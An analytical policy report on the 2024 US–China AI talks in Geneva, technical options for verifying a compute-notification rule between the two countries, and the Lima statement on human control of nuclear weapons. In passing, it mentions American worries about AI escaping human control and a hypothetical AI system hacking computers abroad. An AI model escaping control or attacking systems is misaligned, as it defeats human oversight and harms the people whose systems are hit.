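Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Wang Yi had agreed to the talks in Beijing in April. On Friday 10 May, American officials spent much of a press call explaining what the talks would not include. The talks would produce no "particular deliverables", only an exchange of views, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks*. The United States would not promote technical collaboration or joint research on the most advanced systems, and it would not negotiate its "technology protection policies". These included the chip export controls, which Washington had revised several times in the previous 18 months. *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’* (Han, 2024), in the South China Morning Post, reported that one official expected no joint statement.

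These limits probably protected the Biden administration from critics at home, who had warned since Woodside that China could not be trusted on AI. They also left Chinese officials with little to gain from the meeting beyond hearing American views and stating their own.

According to Han, the officials would discuss how each country defined "risk" and "safety". The talks could have produced the definitions missing at Woodside, but neither government reported afterwards that the two sides had agreed on any.

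The two governments also announced different agendas. The White House wanted to compare how each side understood and addressed "the risks of advanced AI systems". The Chinese foreign ministry listed the technological risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", and said both sides had agreed on these topics, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). The last item was broad enough to include export controls. A China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment expected Beijing to use the meeting to look like "a responsible power" ready to lead on international governance, according to Semafor's *China and US hold AI talks in Geneva this week*.

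### Who attended

The foreign ministry led China's delegation, which also included the internet regulator and the science ministry. After Woodside, it had been unclear which of those two China would send. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, chaired the meeting with two Americans: Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology.

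The two governments published matching lists of the agencies present. The White House named itself, the State Department and the Commerce Department on the American side. China's foreign ministry published its list on the social media platform WeChat, and the website Geopolitechs translated it. Besides the foreign ministry, the Chinese agencies were:

- the Ministry of Science and Technology
- the National Development and Reform Commission, the state economic planner
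- the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
- the Communist Party's Central Foreign Affairs Office.

Neither list includes a defence ministry or any part of the armed forces, although American officials had said on the press call that the delegates would discuss AI's role in military and national security matters. A military officer on loan to the National Security Council could have attended without the armed forces being listed. But the institutions that buy and operate military AI were not formally represented, so nobody there could have spoken for them with much authority.

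The delegates were also not very senior. Manoj Harjani called them "mid-level officials" in *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore. Officials of that rank can explain their governments' policies, but they would have needed approval from above to change an export rule or accept a limit on AI development.

Later accounts disagree about the delegates' technical expertise. Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) says the United States brought technical experts and China brought foreign policy experts. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) says technical expertise was "sorely lacking in Geneva" and that generalist diplomats and National Security Council officials staffed the American channel. The agency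 lists do not fully support either account. Three of the six Chinese bodies dealt with science, industry or internet regulation, so China did not send only diplomats. On the American side, the Commerce Department housed the new US AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models, but neither government said whether anyone from the institute attended.

The Asia Society also notes that neither government put its arms control officials in charge. As a result, verification specialists had no leading role on either side. China's foreign ministry has an arms control department, but it gave the talks to the department that handles relations with the United States. This suggests that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of that relationship.

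### The two readouts

The table compares the two governments' readouts. The American one is a statement by National Security Council spokesperson Adrienne Watson. For China, the table uses the wording of CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), an English version of the foreign ministry's text carried on the Chinese government's website.

| Topic | United States | China |
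|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" |
| Subject of the talks | AI risk and safety | Risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of concern" |
| Link to Woodside | The presidents wanted experts to address the risks of "advanced AI systems" | The presidents reached an "important consensus" |
| Benefits of AI | Sustainable development in rich and poor countries | Social and economic development |
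| Principles | AI should be "safe, secure, and trustworthy" | AI should be "beneficial, safe and fair" |
| International rules | More "global consensus" | A global framework, with the United Nations as the "main channel" |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China) | US "restrictions and repression" |
| Shared conclusion | None | AI brings both opportunities and risks |
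| Next steps | Keep lines of communication open | Keep implementing the presidents' consensus |

According to both readouts, the officials met, described their approaches to risk and found the exchange constructive. Only the Chinese readout reports a shared conclusion, that AI brings both opportunities and risks, which hardly any government would dispute. The White House readout mentions an exchange of "perspectives" and then describes only what the United States said. Neither readout gives a date for another meeting.

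Each country's principles had already appeared in its own policies. "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" comes from the title of Biden's executive order of October 2023, and the Chinese ministry's phrase about "putting people first" echoes Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of the same month. The delegates seem to have presented existing positions, as American officials had said they would.

Keaten and Chan (2024) reported for the Associated Press, in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, that Watson did not explain what misuse she meant. One of the officials on the press call had been a little more specific, saying that China's rapid use of AI for civilian, military and national security purposes often undermined US and allied security. Even this described a general worry rather than a particular act, so China could not have answered it with evidence.

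China's support for a leading UN role was also partly a challenge to Washington. Keaten and Chan observed that it could sideline the United States. An American official had acknowledged before the meeting that the two countries were in "a competition to shape the rules of the road". Both governments favoured international consensus in their readouts, but they wanted to build it in different forums.

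China's state broadcaster, CGTN, rendered the Chinese complaint in English as American "restrictions and repression". Many foreign readers saw the milder "restrictions and pressure", which the Associated Press and Geopolitechs used. The Chinese word translated as "repression" or "pressure", *daya*, means something close to "suppression".

### Export controls at the table

More detailed accounts of the meeting appeared two years later, when Washington was considering new talks. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), four people who attended recalled that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about AI escaping human control as academic. The Chinese officials quickly turned to export controls, which Beijing saw as an effort to hold China back.

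The Times did not name the four or give their nationalities, but its account follows the American side's experience, describing a delegation whose "high hopes" were "abruptly dashed". This is hard to reconcile with the press call, where officials had promised no results. They may have lowered expectations in public while hoping for more in private, or the disappointment may have grown in memory. Singer similarly writes that the Americans wanted a detailed conversation about the most extreme risks and that the Chinese officials were "motivated to lift export controls".

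Singer also describes a possible "chips for safety" trade, in which the United States would ease its controls on advanced chips and China would commit to stronger safety measures. He writes that the idea was rejected in 2024 and should be rejected again, though he does not say that anyone formally proposed it in Geneva. Washington had already ruled out easing the controls by declaring its technology policies non-negotiable before the meeting. It then brought the Commerce Department, which administers the controls, so the Chinese officials could complain to the department directly even if it would not bargain.

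Two American officials have given different explanations for the Chinese delegation's attitude. Sullivan, who had prepared the talks with Wang Yi, told the Times that Chinese officials naturally regard American proposals to limit a capability "as being a trap". He also thought they found extreme risks "a bit abstract". In his view, China was mostly trying to spread AI through its economy and was less focused than American companies on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.

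Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubted that China was uninterested in AGI or unaware of its dangers. He told the Times that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely, and that leaders of China's top laboratories had complained about a shortage of computing power. Some had said they might never catch up with their American competitors. If Remler is right, the Chinese delegates may have understood the American warnings and still preferred to talk about chips because China needed them.

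Either explanation fits what the attendees described. Remler's evidence comes mostly from what Chinese researchers were saying in 2026, so it is weaker evidence of what diplomats believed two years earlier. Sullivan judges their motives as an outsider, but his point about distrust has some support from Chinese scholars. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote in May 2026 that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US", according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

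The public Chinese commentary on Geneva comes mainly from scholars and state media rather than delegates, and the early articles were more positive than the American recollections. Xu and Yang (2024), in *Talks open window for cooperation*, reported in the state newspaper China Daily that experts saw a new platform for the two countries to learn from each other's AI governance. Two weeks after the meeting, Sun and Zhang (2024), in *Keeping the genie bottled*, called the meeting "a key measure to maintain communication and control risks" and asked for regular dialogue.

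Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, later put more of the blame on politics. In the Foreign Policy essay *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) argues that Beijing has consistently wanted "substantive technical engagement rather than politicized discussions". The four attendees remembered nearly the opposite. Xiao also asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, because technical cooperation needs some trust. On this view, a Chinese delegate who raised export controls in Geneva was addressing an obstacle to safety talks, though many Americans would have seen the remark as a change of subject.

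A few days before the Geneva meeting, Reuters reported that the Biden administration planned to restrict foreign access to advanced American AI models as well as chips. Chinese officials could reasonably have wondered whether anything they disclosed about their own models would help Washington choose its next restrictions. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two governments kept chip controls out of their AI talks in Manhattan in September 2026.

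Sullivan's published assessment of Geneva is milder than the attendees' account in the Times. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) writes that the talks "didn’t produce any significant results" but that both sides identified "critical areas of risk that required further work". He does not name those areas, and the readouts do not list them either. Sullivan did not lead the delegation, and he was arguing for new talks, which gave him a reason to emphasise what the first round had achieved. His claim may well be accurate, but without a published list, nobody outside the two governments can tell whether they identified the same risks.

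### Whether the officials discussed nuclear weapons

The State Department had been pressing China and Russia to match the American declaration that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons. On the press call before Geneva, a reporter asked an official whether the United States would prioritize this issue. *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* (Martina and Hunnicutt, 2024) reports that the official expected to discuss "the full range of risks" but would not give specifics. Neither readout mentions nuclear weapons.

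Press accounts of the talks conflict. Bloomberg reported that officials on both sides stressed a shared desire to prevent nightmares "like a computer-triggered nuclear war". Six months later, Reuters reported that the talks "are not believed to have touched on nuclear weapons decision-making", in a story the Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran as *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024).

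Bloomberg's report came sooner after the meeting, and details such as the broken coffee machine suggest that its reporters spoke to people who were there. Reuters did not say whose belief it was reporting. The two accounts could both be right if the delegates said they all feared an accidental nuclear war but did not discuss who or what could order a launch.

Other evidence suggests that the delegates did not negotiate on human control over nuclear weapons. The lists of participants include no defence agency, and arms control officials did not lead either side. A week after the meeting, Harjani proposed the issue as a subject for future talks. Sullivan writes that the sentence Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 took more than a year to negotiate. Work on it must therefore have begun before Woodside, at least six months before Geneva. After Woodside, Biden's aides said that Sullivan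 would pursue the nuclear question with Wang Yi.

The Geneva dialogue may have helped lead to the Lima agreement by showing that the two governments could discuss AI at all, but the newsletter article that quotes Cai overstates its role in saying that it "produced" the agreement. By Sullivan's dates, the nuclear negotiation had started before the Geneva meeting, and it probably ran through other officials.

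### The second round that never took place

China's foreign ministry called Geneva the "first meeting" of a dialogue, which implied there would be others. Geopolitechs also expected a second round, since both governments had described the talks as constructive and wanted to stay in touch.

Sullivan and Wang discussed AI again near Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024) that the two sides had agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". The White House reported only that the two men had discussed "progress and next steps" on the Woodside commitments, including AI safety and risk. Both governments announced a call between regional military commanders, but only China announced another round of AI talks. The Chinese text from Woodside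 had also been firmer than the American one about holding talks.

The phrase "at an appropriate time" set no deadline, and Biden left office on 20 January 2025 without a second round. Xiao confirms that the May 2024 meeting was the last official US–China dialogue on AI for more than two years.

Neither government publicly explained why the talks did not resume under Biden. The August meeting took place only ten weeks before the presidential election. Sullivan told the Times that Xi and Wang had accepted the need for cooperation but felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected "a longer-term process". Beijing may also have seen little point in a new round with an outgoing administration, though no Chinese official has said so.

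Harjani had warned in May 2024 that a Trump administration might suspend the talks. During the transition, Sullivan urged Trump's team to continue them, but found that its members "didn't seem particularly interested". Center's envoy position at the State Department also disappeared. The Asia Society attributes the collapse mainly to staffing the talks with generalists who lacked technical capacity and authority over advanced models. This explanation has some merit, since the US AI Safety Institute survived the change of president under a new name while the diplomatic channel did not. But a better-staffed dialogue would still have needed a president who wanted it, and Sullivan's account suggests that the new administration at first did not want one.

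Roytburg (2026) reported in Fortune (*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*) that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an AI dialogue, and that officials met for it that September, 28 months after the Geneva talks.

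## What monitoring a commitment on advanced AI would have needed

The Woodside and Geneva meetings left the two governments with nothing to check about each other's AI models. To see what checking would have involved, suppose Biden and Xi had agreed at Woodside that each government would notify the other before any developer on its territory began a training run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Neither government publicly proposed such a rule. It would have required only a warning, as New START did when Russia shipped a new missile from the factory, and would not have limited anyone's research.

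Even a rule this simple needs definitions. Developers often train a model in stages, so the governments would have to agree whether the stages count as one run. They would have to decide how to count operations on less precise numbers, since chips perform those faster. They would also need a rule for companies that rent chips abroad. If a Chinese company trained a model in Malaysia, the wording above would not oblige either government to report it.

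### What outsiders could see of a 10²⁶ FLOP run

Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. In a large training run it spends much of its time waiting for data, so it may reach only 40 percent of that speed. The run would then need:

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

A developer with 30,000 chips would finish in about 96 days, and one with 100,000 chips in 29 days.

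*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW). At that rate, 30,000 chips would draw 30 MW, roughly as much as 25,000 American homes, and use about 69 gigawatt-hours over the 96 days.

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, and a satellite could photograph the equipment that removes it. A data centre drawing 10 MW needs tall cooling towers or large water chillers, although its chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one beside a building this small stands out. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. This is a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a photograph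 would show only that a data centre existed, not whether it was training a model.

A power company would notice a customer drawing 30 MW day and night but would have trouble telling what the customer was doing, because smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power. The US government has identified 137 domestic cryptocurrency mining sites, with an average capacity of 75 MW. American officials would also need the cooperation of China's state-owned grid companies to see Chinese records.

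The chip seller would probably have known the most. An order of 30,000 H100s, at about $30,000 each, would have cost $900 million and made up 6 percent of the roughly 500,000 that Nvidia shipped in 2023, so Nvidia would have known who placed it. But US export controls barred Nvidia from selling H100s to China, so a Chinese developer would have used weaker Nvidia chips, Huawei chips, or smuggled ones. Washington had no easy way to get Huawei's sales records. Even a cooperative seller knows only who bought the chips, and the buyer may rent them to someone else.

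### Domestic rules that could have supplied declarations

Both governments were already collecting information about AI models at home. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report current and planned training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations. It also required owners of very large computing clusters to report their location and computing power. The cluster threshold was 10²⁰ operations a second, equal to 100,000 chips at the speed assumed here. The owner of 30,000 chips would therefore have had to report the run but not the cluster.

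In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making these reports a quarterly requirement. It had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

China's interim measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Companies offering the public a service that could influence opinion had to assess its security and file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. The filings deal mainly with training data and banned content. The requirement to file has no compute threshold, and it does not cover a company that uses a model only internally. The regulator typically receives the filing when a company is preparing to release a model, too late to learn of a training run before it starts.

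The United States had a suitable threshold, but it was set in an executive order that the next president could cancel. China's system was more settled but used an unsuitable trigger. Neither country's rules required officials to pass anything to a foreign government, so the notification rule would have needed new arrangements in both countries.

California has since restored part of the American system with a frontier AI law, passed in 2025, that also applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law's approach, in which companies disclose how they manage risks and government bodies check what they disclose. A US state cannot commit the country to share such information with China, but federal officials could build on its rules.

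### Declarations and chip accounts

A government could break the notification rule in three ways. It could describe a large run as a smaller one, leave the run out of its reports on a data centre the other side knows about, or carry it out at a secret data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed around similar kinds of cheating.

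The system starts with declarations, in which owners of large clusters report what they have and how they use it. The other government then tries to check whether the reports are accurate and complete. On their own, declarations would catch only careless mistakes, because a government that meant to cheat would lie. But they would commit each side to specific claims that other evidence could contradict, and they would reveal where the data centres are and roughly when a new model was coming. Baker and colleagues consider the ownership of chips less sensitive than their use, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

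Under chip accounting, inspectors would track the locations of a random sample of chips from the factory to the scrapyard, which would catch a government moving chips to a secret site. Suppose China registered a million chips and secretly moved 30,000 of them. If inspectors asked to see 100 registered chips chosen at random, the probability of finding at least one missing would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 percent.

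A register would miss any chips not entered in it. New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and that three firms make the fast memory these processors need. But China is building up its own production, so American inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories. The register would reveal each manufacturer's output and customers, which might include the armed forces.

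A second kind of accounting covers what the chips are used for. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing between research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) think basic auditing would not withstand determined cheating, but that stronger measures could limit the error to about 6 percent.

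For the notification rule, even a 6 percent margin could be too large. A company with a million H100s has 365 million chip-days a year, and 6 percent of that is about 22 million, enough for seven unreported runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Only a company with fewer than about 132,000 chips would be unable to hide a whole run within that margin in a year. Auditing with this margin could show that a company had cut its research by half, but it could not rule out a single large run.

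### Inspectors and measuring devices

Inspectors could visit a declared data centre, count its chips and install cameras to check nobody removed them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says governments could start doing this immediately if they allowed each other in. Inspectors would catch a false declaration of a data centre's size. If they could also demand to visit suspicious buildings, they might find a secret data centre.

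Counting chips is much like counting re-entry vehicles under New START, but it reveals less about compliance. A missile with too many warheads is itself a violation, whereas a room with 30,000 chips is legal until somebody starts an unreported run, which inspectors could not detect by looking at the racks. Inspectors would also see the building's layout, equipment and some of its security, so the host would insist on managed access. Auditors could instead direct a video tour from abroad, a method that *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates as relatively established, though still fairly invasive.

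To learn what the chips are doing, the governments would need measurements from inside the data centre, some of which could come from the chips themselves. Some chips already have secure boot, which lets them run only approved basic software. That software could make each chip keep a signed record of its work, which would expose false descriptions and unreported runs. In principle, encryption would let the other government check whether the recorded work complied with the rule without seeing the model.

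American officials would then have to trust records produced by Huawei's chips, and Chinese officials would have to trust Nvidia's. Such features have a poor security record. Baker and colleagues cite 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in the relevant Intel and AMD technologies. If the flaws were in the hardware, the owners might have to replace the chips, which would cost about $120 billion for four million H100s.

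Separate devices avoid some of these problems because both governments could inspect their design and attach them to existing chips. Thousands of chips training one model must constantly exchange data, so a device on the cables between them could record a sample and compare it with the declared work. The device would miss an unreported run if it covered too few cables, and the strongest versions need redesigned networking hardware. It would also handle some of the developer's most valuable data, so the host would have to ensure that only the result of the comparison left the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a simpler measuring point, the link between the data centre and the outside world, but does not try to find undeclared computing.

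Scher and Thiergart suggest making large training runs impractical at data centres that are supposed only to serve customers. Technicians would connect chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow links could carry a model's answers but not the much larger volume of data that training needs.

Sensors can also measure a chip's electricity use without accessing its data. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of current with a coil around the supply cable. Kimpson then fitted a statistical model to permitted work (idling and answering queries). The resulting monitor detected all 188 episodes in which Kimpson hid training among ordinary queries, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

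A data centre is much harder to monitor than a laboratory setup. At the same false alarm rate, 30,000 chips with a sensor each would produce about 82,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a large run would set off thousands of sensors at once. A more serious weakness is that the monitor depends on an honest recording of permitted work. When Kimpson included training in that recording, the monitor could miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording themselves.

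The notification rule also allows training, so detecting training would not be enough. Inspectors would have to add up the training on every chip and decide which parts belonged to the same run. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, considers this more demanding than confirming that chips do no training at all. In March 2023, before Woodside, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed one way to do it. Chips would save occasional snapshots of a model during training, so that inspectors could later rerun short segments and check whether the results matched the developer's account.

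Rerunning a segment requires the developer's code and data, so both governments would have to trust the computer that does it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a neutral data centre that the two sides would build and guard together. It would receive the secret material and release only the result of the test.

### Staff and national technical means

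Training a leading model takes many people, any of whom might reveal a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could expose all three kinds of cheating, including attempts to tamper with sensors or chips, and would be quick to set up.

The success of staff interviews and whistleblowing would depend on how many people knew about a secret training run and how loyal they were. A government could assign the run to a small, closely watched team, and Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of staff needed. Without legal protection, an engineer who told a foreign government about such a run would risk prosecution for espionage in either country. Interviews could also reveal trade secrets, so the governments would have to agree on a narrow list of questions.

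National technical means include satellites, which could show new data centres and power lines, and intercepted messages, which might reveal what a developer was doing there. The host would not have to disclose anything, but an accuser might have to expose its own sources to make its case. Harack and colleagues doubt that states can reliably follow the details of a rival's computing this way, even with spies and hackers. These methods would be more useful for finding undeclared data centres than for showing what happened inside declared ones.

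### What was ready in 2024 and 2026

Two years of research improved the measuring devices, but the other methods changed much less.

| Method | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Both governments collected some reports at home | The US federal order is gone, and California's law is in force |
| Chip accounting | Sales and export records, but no shared register | Still no shared register |
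| On-site inspection | Ready if the host allowed access (Scher and Thiergart) | Ready on the same condition |
| Devices outside the chip | Mostly designs | Current sensing works in a laboratory test (Kimpson) |
| Features inside the chip | Probably too weak against a state's hackers | New designs would take years to spread |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Ready, given access and legal protection | Unchanged |
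| National technical means | In use | In use |

In 2024 the governments could have begun monitoring with declarations, inspections and satellite imagery. Together these would probably have exposed an undeclared new data centre with 30,000 chips if the side that built it had not tried hard to hide it. They would not have shown whether a declared data centre had spent three months on one unreported training run.

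*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes inspections as "currently deployable" but too labour-intensive to be continuous. For other methods, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one type of secure device in under two years, while Harack and colleagues thought some devices might take only months. Verification needs more than working devices, however, and Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, Safe AI Forum, November 2026) still calls for further research and testing to find arrangements both countries would accept.

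### How a developer could get around the rule

A developer could divide a training run among many buildings. Thirty sites with 1,000 chips each would draw only about 1 MW apiece, and their cooling units would look like those on a hospital or hotel. Training across distant sites is harder because the connections are slower, but Harack and colleagues assume that developers would lose little efficiency, so as to test their proposals under difficult conditions. Satellites would be little help in detecting such a run. Chip accounting and whistleblowers could still work, since the developer would need just as many chips and probably more staff.

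The developer could also use chips that nobody is tracking. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest but would leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for 33 clusters of 30,000. Those chips are probably scattered among many owners, but Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

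Developers would have less reason to hide their training under a notification rule than under a ban, because they could train openly once their government had sent a notice. The most likely exceptions are military and intelligence projects, because the notice itself would reveal that they exist.

As training became more efficient, the rule would weaken even if nobody cheated. Suppose the computing needed for a given level of ability halved every year. A model that took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in November 2023 would take 10²⁶ a year later and 2.5 × 10²⁵ by November 2026, far below the threshold. The governments could lower the threshold, but they would have to monitor many more developers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor it from 10²². At the chip speed assumed here, 16 chips could finish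 a run of 10²² FLOP in 18 days. Monitoring runs that small would extend to universities and small companies and be far more intrusive than anything the two governments discussed in Geneva.

Some risks depend little on the size of the original training run. After that run, developers improve a model by training it further on particular tasks, and can connect it to software that lets it act on its own. A company could download a published model and do both without using anywhere near 10²⁶ FLOP. Scher and colleagues include a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for this later training, which would be even harder to monitor.

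The count also would not show how anyone uses a finished model. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) deals with unauthorised development and leaves unauthorised use, including use in nuclear systems, to future research. The other government would learn from a notice under the hypothetical rule that a powerful model might be coming, but not whether the model was safe or how its owner planned to use it.

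### Sharing test methods and incident reports

The governments could have started with a step that needed no inspectors or access to foreign data centres. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) recommends a "modest and pragmatic" approach called "AI safety in parallel". One modest step would be to exchange methods for testing whether a model can, for example, help someone break into a computer network. Each government could run the other's test on its own country's models and decide for itself whether the test was any good.

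Sharing tests has risks too. A detailed test of whether a model can help with biological weapons could give the recipient dangerous knowledge, and developers could train a model to pass a test they had seen. Harack and colleagues therefore advise states to keep part of their tests secret. If the governments also exchanged results, neither could be sure that the other had tested its strongest model. Secure computing could eventually help. Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute worked with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run safety tests on hardware designed to keep both the test and the model confidential.

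Incident reports would give each government warning of failures that could also happen at home. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes working groups that include technical officials and industry representatives, with a joint review after an incident. The proposal borrows the format of the two militaries' maritime safety meetings. The United States proposed an incident alert to China in September 2026, as Stanciuc reported.

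A government could easily leave an embarrassing incident out of its reports, and if the damage stayed inside the country, the other government might never know. But if an AI system broke into computers abroad, the victims would have their own evidence, as American companies did when Chinese hackers entered their networks. The other government could compare that evidence with the reports it received.

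## Lima, November 2024: human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". At Woodside they had agreed only to hold meetings, but this statement concerned how the two countries should behave. The United States had adopted a broader version of the principle in 2022 and had been asking other countries to do the same since early 2023, but the sentence China accepted leaves out most of what made that version broader.

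### The American policy

The United States put its commitment in writing in July 2022, in a working paper it submitted with France and the United Kingdom to a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty recognises these three countries, Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states. In the paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), the three governments promised to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons, and called this long-standing policy.

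That October, the US Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) restated the promise as keeping a human "in the loop" for the President's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. The policy covers warning and assessment, because they help to inform those decisions, as well as the order and the launch. It allows software at all these stages but requires a person to take part in every critical action.

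Neither document explains what taking part means. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* cites a Defense Department definition from 2012, under which a human is in the loop if a weapon needs an operator to select and authorise its targets. A person who can only interrupt an automated attack is "on the loop". This definition suits a drone better than an early-warning centre, where the officers on duty don't select targets and only report what they think the sensors have detected.

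On 24 October 2024, about three weeks before Lima, Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), released with it, turned the policy into a rule for American agencies, which may not use AI "with the intent or purpose to" remove the human from actions critical to the President's nuclear decisions. Liang (2024) points out in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* that agencies can seek waivers from some of the framework's other requirements but not from this ban. The framework is still only executive policy. A committee of the National Security Council can amend it, and a footnote states that it creates no right enforceable in court.

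The policy outlasted Biden's presidency. Congress endorsed a version of it in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, and the Trump administration repeated it in May 2026 in a report for the next NPT review conference, according to the Arms Control Association.

### Appeals to other nuclear powers

In February 2023 the State Department tried to get other governments to adopt the principle. It presented the first version of its declaration on military AI at a conference in The Hague. The clause on nuclear weapons was a "cardinal proposal", according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. American officials dropped the clause nine months later so that more governments would sign.

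Sullivan (2023) took up the idea on 2 June 2023 in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan for the Arms Control Association*. He wanted the five NPT nuclear powers to begin by notifying one another of missile launches. He listed four further steps they might take, including keeping a human in the loop for the "command, control, and employment of nuclear weapons". The human-in-the-loop step was one possible measure for five countries, though an article in the Deccan Herald described it as a plan for "a global accord" under which AI could never authorise nuclear use. Sullivan also complained that China would not "compartmentalize strategic stability", meaning that it would not discuss nuclear risks separately from its other disputes with Washington.

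On 2 May 2024, twelve days before the Geneva talks, Paul Dean, an official in the State Department's arms control bureau, told reporters, "We would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation," according to Fox News. He put the American commitment more simply than the 2022 documents had, saying that the decision to use nuclear weapons "would only be made by a human being", which is close to what China later accepted.

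In September 2024, China attended a summit on military AI in Seoul but did not sign a broader text, the non-binding "Blueprint for Action", Fortune (2024) reported. About 60 of the 100 countries present adopted the blueprint, which repeated the 2022 language on informing and executing nuclear decisions. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* cited experts who said China had signalled at the United Nations that powerful weapons should stay under human control, but had avoided direct statements on the subject.

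### The arms control talks that China suspended

Separate talks on nuclear weapons had broken down in the meantime. On 6 November 2023 (Gupta gives 7 November), Sun Xiaobo, the Chinese foreign ministry's director-general for arms control, met Assistant Secretary of State Mallory Stewart in Washington. It was the first such meeting in nearly five years. *China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2023) lists subjects from the NPT to outer space, but not AI.

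Besides launch notifications, the Americans proposed a crisis hotline and measures to avoid incidents in space, according to *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024). They also hoped to learn more about China's growing arsenal, but a senior US official said the next day, "I wouldn't say we learned anything new from them" (Kuramitsu, 2023, *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks*).

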